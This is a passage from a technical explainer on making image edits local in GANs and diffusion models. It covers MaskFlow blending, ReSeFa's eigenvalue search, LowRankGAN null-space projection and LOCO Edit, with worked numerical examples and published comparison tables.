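Here x is the original, y is the model's current estimate of the edited picture, ∇ means the differences between neighbouring positions, and m̃ is a blurred copy of the mask. The three terms preserve the new texture, preserve its colours deep inside the region, and bring the picture back to the original towards the edge. The blur extends past the user's outline, so the method deliberately changes a thin strip outside it.

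*MaskFlow* approximately solves this problem at each of 50 generation steps, using 50 rounds of updates each time. Blending only the finished picture can hide a jump in brightness, but it can't repair a leg that doesn't meet the body. Blending at every step gives the model a chance to correct the shape as well.

The method also gives the background less noise than the region. If the region's share of noise is σ, which falls from 1 to 0 during generation, the background's share is σ^1.5. When the region is half noise, the background is about 35% noise, so the model has a clearer picture of what the region must fit. This requires extra training, which gives errors in a small region more weight so that errors in the rest of the picture don't outweigh them. *MaskFlow* reports better results than competing editors on both photographs and infographics. The method takes written instructions, but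 its blending step would also work for a picture in which a researcher has added a feature direction.

### Which blocks to restore

Editors can also copy original activations back inside the network, as Goncharova and colleagues do at patches outside their masks. The choice of blocks matters as well as the choice of patches. Choosing 9 of FLUX.1-dev's 57 blocks allows about 9 billion combinations, so Goncharova and colleagues trained a program to sample sets of blocks and favour those with a high value of

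0.15 · CLIPScore − LPIPS

On 60 pictures, the resulting set of nine blocks changed the picture less than a set of 18 from an earlier editor, RF-Edit, but the results matched the prompt slightly less well. The nine blocks also had a lower LPIPS than all 50 random sets of nine that were tested. But 20 of those random sets scored higher on the combined objective, so the search had found blocks that preserved the picture well but had not found the best compromise between preserving it and matching the prompt. Changing the weight given to the prompt changed which blocks the search chose, and the sets chosen at the two extremes had no blocks in common, so probably no single set suits every edit.

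### Finding directions that act only inside

Blending corrects changes outside the region after an edit has caused them. The alternative is to find a direction that changes little outside the region.

Let G be a generator and z the list of numbers it turns into a picture. A small step of size α along a direction v gives

G(z + αv) ≈ G(z) + αJv

where J is the generator's Jacobian, with one row for each pixel value and one column for each entry of z. Collect the rows for pixels inside the region in a matrix J_in and the rest in J_out. The squared change is then about α²‖J_in v‖² inside the region and α²‖J_out v‖² outside it. A good local direction has a large value of

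S(v) = ‖J_in v‖² / ‖J_out v‖²

The step size cancels, so S depends only on the direction. Suppose z has two entries, and let J_in = diag(3, 1) and J_out = diag(2, 0.1), where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Direction v | Inside change | Outside change | S(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |

A method that maximised only the effect on the region would select (1, 0). The direction (0, 1) is weaker but far more local. Three steps along it change the region as much as one step along (1, 0), but change the outside by 0.3 instead of 2.

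To find the best direction in general, set the gradient of S to zero. This gives

J_inᵀ J_in v = S · J_outᵀ J_out v

which is a generalised eigenvalue problem, a standard kind of equation that software can solve directly. Each solution v comes with its own value of S, and the largest value belongs to the most local direction. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022) use this approach in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* and call their method ReSeFa.

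The ratio can be high even for a direction that changes almost nothing anywhere. If a third entry added to z changes the region by 0.01 and the outside by 0.0001, its score is 10,000, the highest of the three, although the edit would be invisible at any normal strength. ReSeFa prevents this by adding to the outside term a constant equal to a thousandth of the sum of the diagonal of J_outᵀ J_out. In this example the constant is about 0.004, so the three scores become 2.25, 71 and 0.025, and (0, 1, 0) is again the best direction.

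### Projecting a chosen direction

ReSeFa finds the changes a generator can make most locally, and a person then has to look at the results and name them. LowRankGAN, by Zhu, Feng and colleagues, uses null-space projection to make a direction the researcher already has, such as one for stripes, more local.

The null space of J_out contains every direction that leaves the outside unchanged. In practice, the Jacobian of a real generator has hardly any such directions, because nearly every one changes a few pixels slightly. LowRankGAN treats these slight changes as noise. It splits the matrix JᵀJ for a region into a simple part, built from a few strong directions, and a sparse remainder, then keeps only the simple part. If the columns of B are the strong directions for the outside, the projected direction is

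v′ = (I − B Bᵀ) v

where I is the identity matrix. The formula subtracts from v everything that lies along the columns of B.

With the same J_in and J_out as before, (1, 0) is the only direction that strongly changes the outside. The edit v = (0.8, 0.6) changes the region by 2.47 and the outside by 1.60. The projection removes that direction and leaves (0, 0.6), which changes the region by 0.6 and the outside by 0.06. The score S rises from 2.4 to 100, but the edit loses about three quarters of its effect on the region, so the researcher will need a higher strength.

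If v had been (1, 0), the projection would have left nothing. That result would be worth reporting because it would mean that, near this picture, the generator cannot make the change without altering the surroundings, a limitation that blending would hide. A projected direction may also no longer represent stripes, so it needs the same tests as any new direction.

LowRankGAN can relax the projection by leaving the weaker outside directions out of B. This allows the chin to move when a mouth opens.

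### Tests on image generators

Zhu, Feng and colleagues measured the effect of projection on faces from StyleGAN2. For closing the eyes, the average squared change outside the region fell 29%, from 0.0014 to 0.00099. For closing the mouth, it fell 68%, from 0.00063 to 0.00020. FID also improved, from 9.14 to 8.01 for the eyes and from 9.47 to 7.69 for the mouth, so making the edits more local didn't make the pictures less natural.

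A direction that LowRankGAN found in one picture worked in others. When one direction for closing the eyes was applied to 10,000 faces with open eyes, a segmentation model found almost no visible eye in about 90% of the edited faces. Twelve students compared edits that added a smile, and LowRankGAN received 56.0% of the 595 valid votes, SeFa 37.6% and GANSpace 5.4%. The students judged overall editing quality, so the votes don't separately measure changes outside the region.

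*Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* compares ReSeFa with LowRankGAN and with StyleSpace, which uses labelled outlines to find individual channels that control parts of a picture. The table gives the change outside the region as the average squared difference multiplied by 10,000. The identity score comes from a face recognition network and measures how similar the person looks before and after the edit, with higher scores being better.

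| Edit | Outside change: StyleSpace | LowRankGAN | ReSeFa | Identity: StyleSpace | LowRankGAN | ReSeFa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close eyes | 2.31 | 5.61 | 2.51 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Close mouth | 2.43 | 4.96 | 2.11 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Add lipstick | 0.63 | 8.44 | 1.53 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Enlarge nose | 0.98 | 5.52 | 1.64 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

ReSeFa changed the area outside the target region less than LowRankGAN in every edit and preserved identity best. StyleSpace had the least outside change in three of the four edits, but this may partly be because its edits were weaker, since it sometimes failed to close the eyes and changed the eye region little. An edit can also change little outside the region and still look unnatural. StyleSpace's lipstick edits had the least outside change in the whole table but the worst FID, 57.12, compared with 38.41 for ReSeFa and 32.33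 for LowRankGAN.

ReSeFa was also faster: it found directions for a region in half a second, compared with 10 seconds for StyleSpace and 393 seconds for LowRankGAN. LowRankGAN needs settings that depend on the generator and the region, and *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* reports that poor choices give poor edits.

Neither LowRankGAN nor ReSeFa can reliably close just one eye. Both eyes are usually open or closed together in the generators' training faces, so a direction for one eye tends to move the other too. ReSeFa also has trouble editing a single tooth or nostril. LowRankGAN gives much the same edit for a rough box as for an exact outline, which is convenient but means that the mask can't set a precise border. These limits matter for editing a horse's flank, because a generator may have learned to change the coat only as a whole.

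*LinkGAN*, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), links a few entries of the latent code to a chosen region, such as a single eye or the right half of a picture. Drawing new random values for those entries changes only that region's content. Random values don't let a researcher choose a particular feature, such as stripes, so a feature edit would still need a direction within those entries.

### The same search in diffusion models

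In *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted null-space projection to diffusion models. At any point during denoising, a diffusion model's output implies an estimate of the finished image. Chen and colleagues found that at moderate noise levels, this estimate responds almost linearly to changes in the noisy image. A few directions account for most of the response, which makes the Jacobians much easier to approximate.

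Their method, LOCO Edit, has five steps:

1. Convert the photograph to a noisy image, 50% to 70% of the way to pure noise.
2. Estimate the five directions that most affect the finished picture inside the mask, and choose one.
3. Estimate the five directions that most affect it outside the mask, and project the chosen direction away from them.
4. Add the projected direction to the noisy image once, at the chosen strength.
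5. Denoise the result.

Because the projection removes only five outside directions, weaker effects on the background can remain. The prediction of a local effect also holds only while the response stays close to linear. In the reported tests, the linear approximation worked for large steps at 70% noise but much less well near the clean image.

If the five inside directions do not include the feature the researcher wants, LOCO Edit can start from text. It compares the estimates for prompts such as "portrait of a man" and "portrait of a man with glasses", keeps the difference inside the mask, and uses the Jacobian to find a change in the noisy image that would produce it. The same method could compare the estimates for a brown horse and a striped one.

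Human evaluators counted an edit as successful if it changed the intended property and preserved unrelated regions. Chen and colleagues also report LPIPS and SSIM between the original and edited images.

| Method | Successful local edits | LPIPS (lower means less change) | SSIM (higher means less change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO Edit | 80% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Blended Diffusion | 55% | 0.03 | 0.94 |
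| Four methods without a mask | 32–47% | 0.13–0.22 | 0.60–0.68 |

Blended Diffusion preserved the pictures best but succeeded less often. In several of the examples, it made no edit inside the mask or made the wrong one, and an edit that does nothing gets excellent scores for preservation. LPIPS and SSIM also include the edited region here, so LOCO Edit's worse scores may partly reflect edits that worked. The success rate combines the intended change with preservation, so it doesn't show how often each method failed at one or the other. A researcher studying features can easily combine the two approaches by finding a local direction, recording how much it changes outside the mask, and then blending in the original background.

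Jacobians are still hard to compute for large models. For the 256-pixel models that Kouzelis and colleagues used, the full matrix would have about 6 billion entries, so they estimated its strongest directions without storing it. *GeoEdit* (2026) avoids Jacobians by generating a small group of nearby pictures and using their differences to estimate how realistic pictures can vary. After each editing step, it adds a little noise and then removes it to correct any drift towards unrealistic pictures. These corrections keep the picture plausible but don't keep the background fixed, so a local edit would still need a test of how much each direction changes the picture inside and outside the mask.
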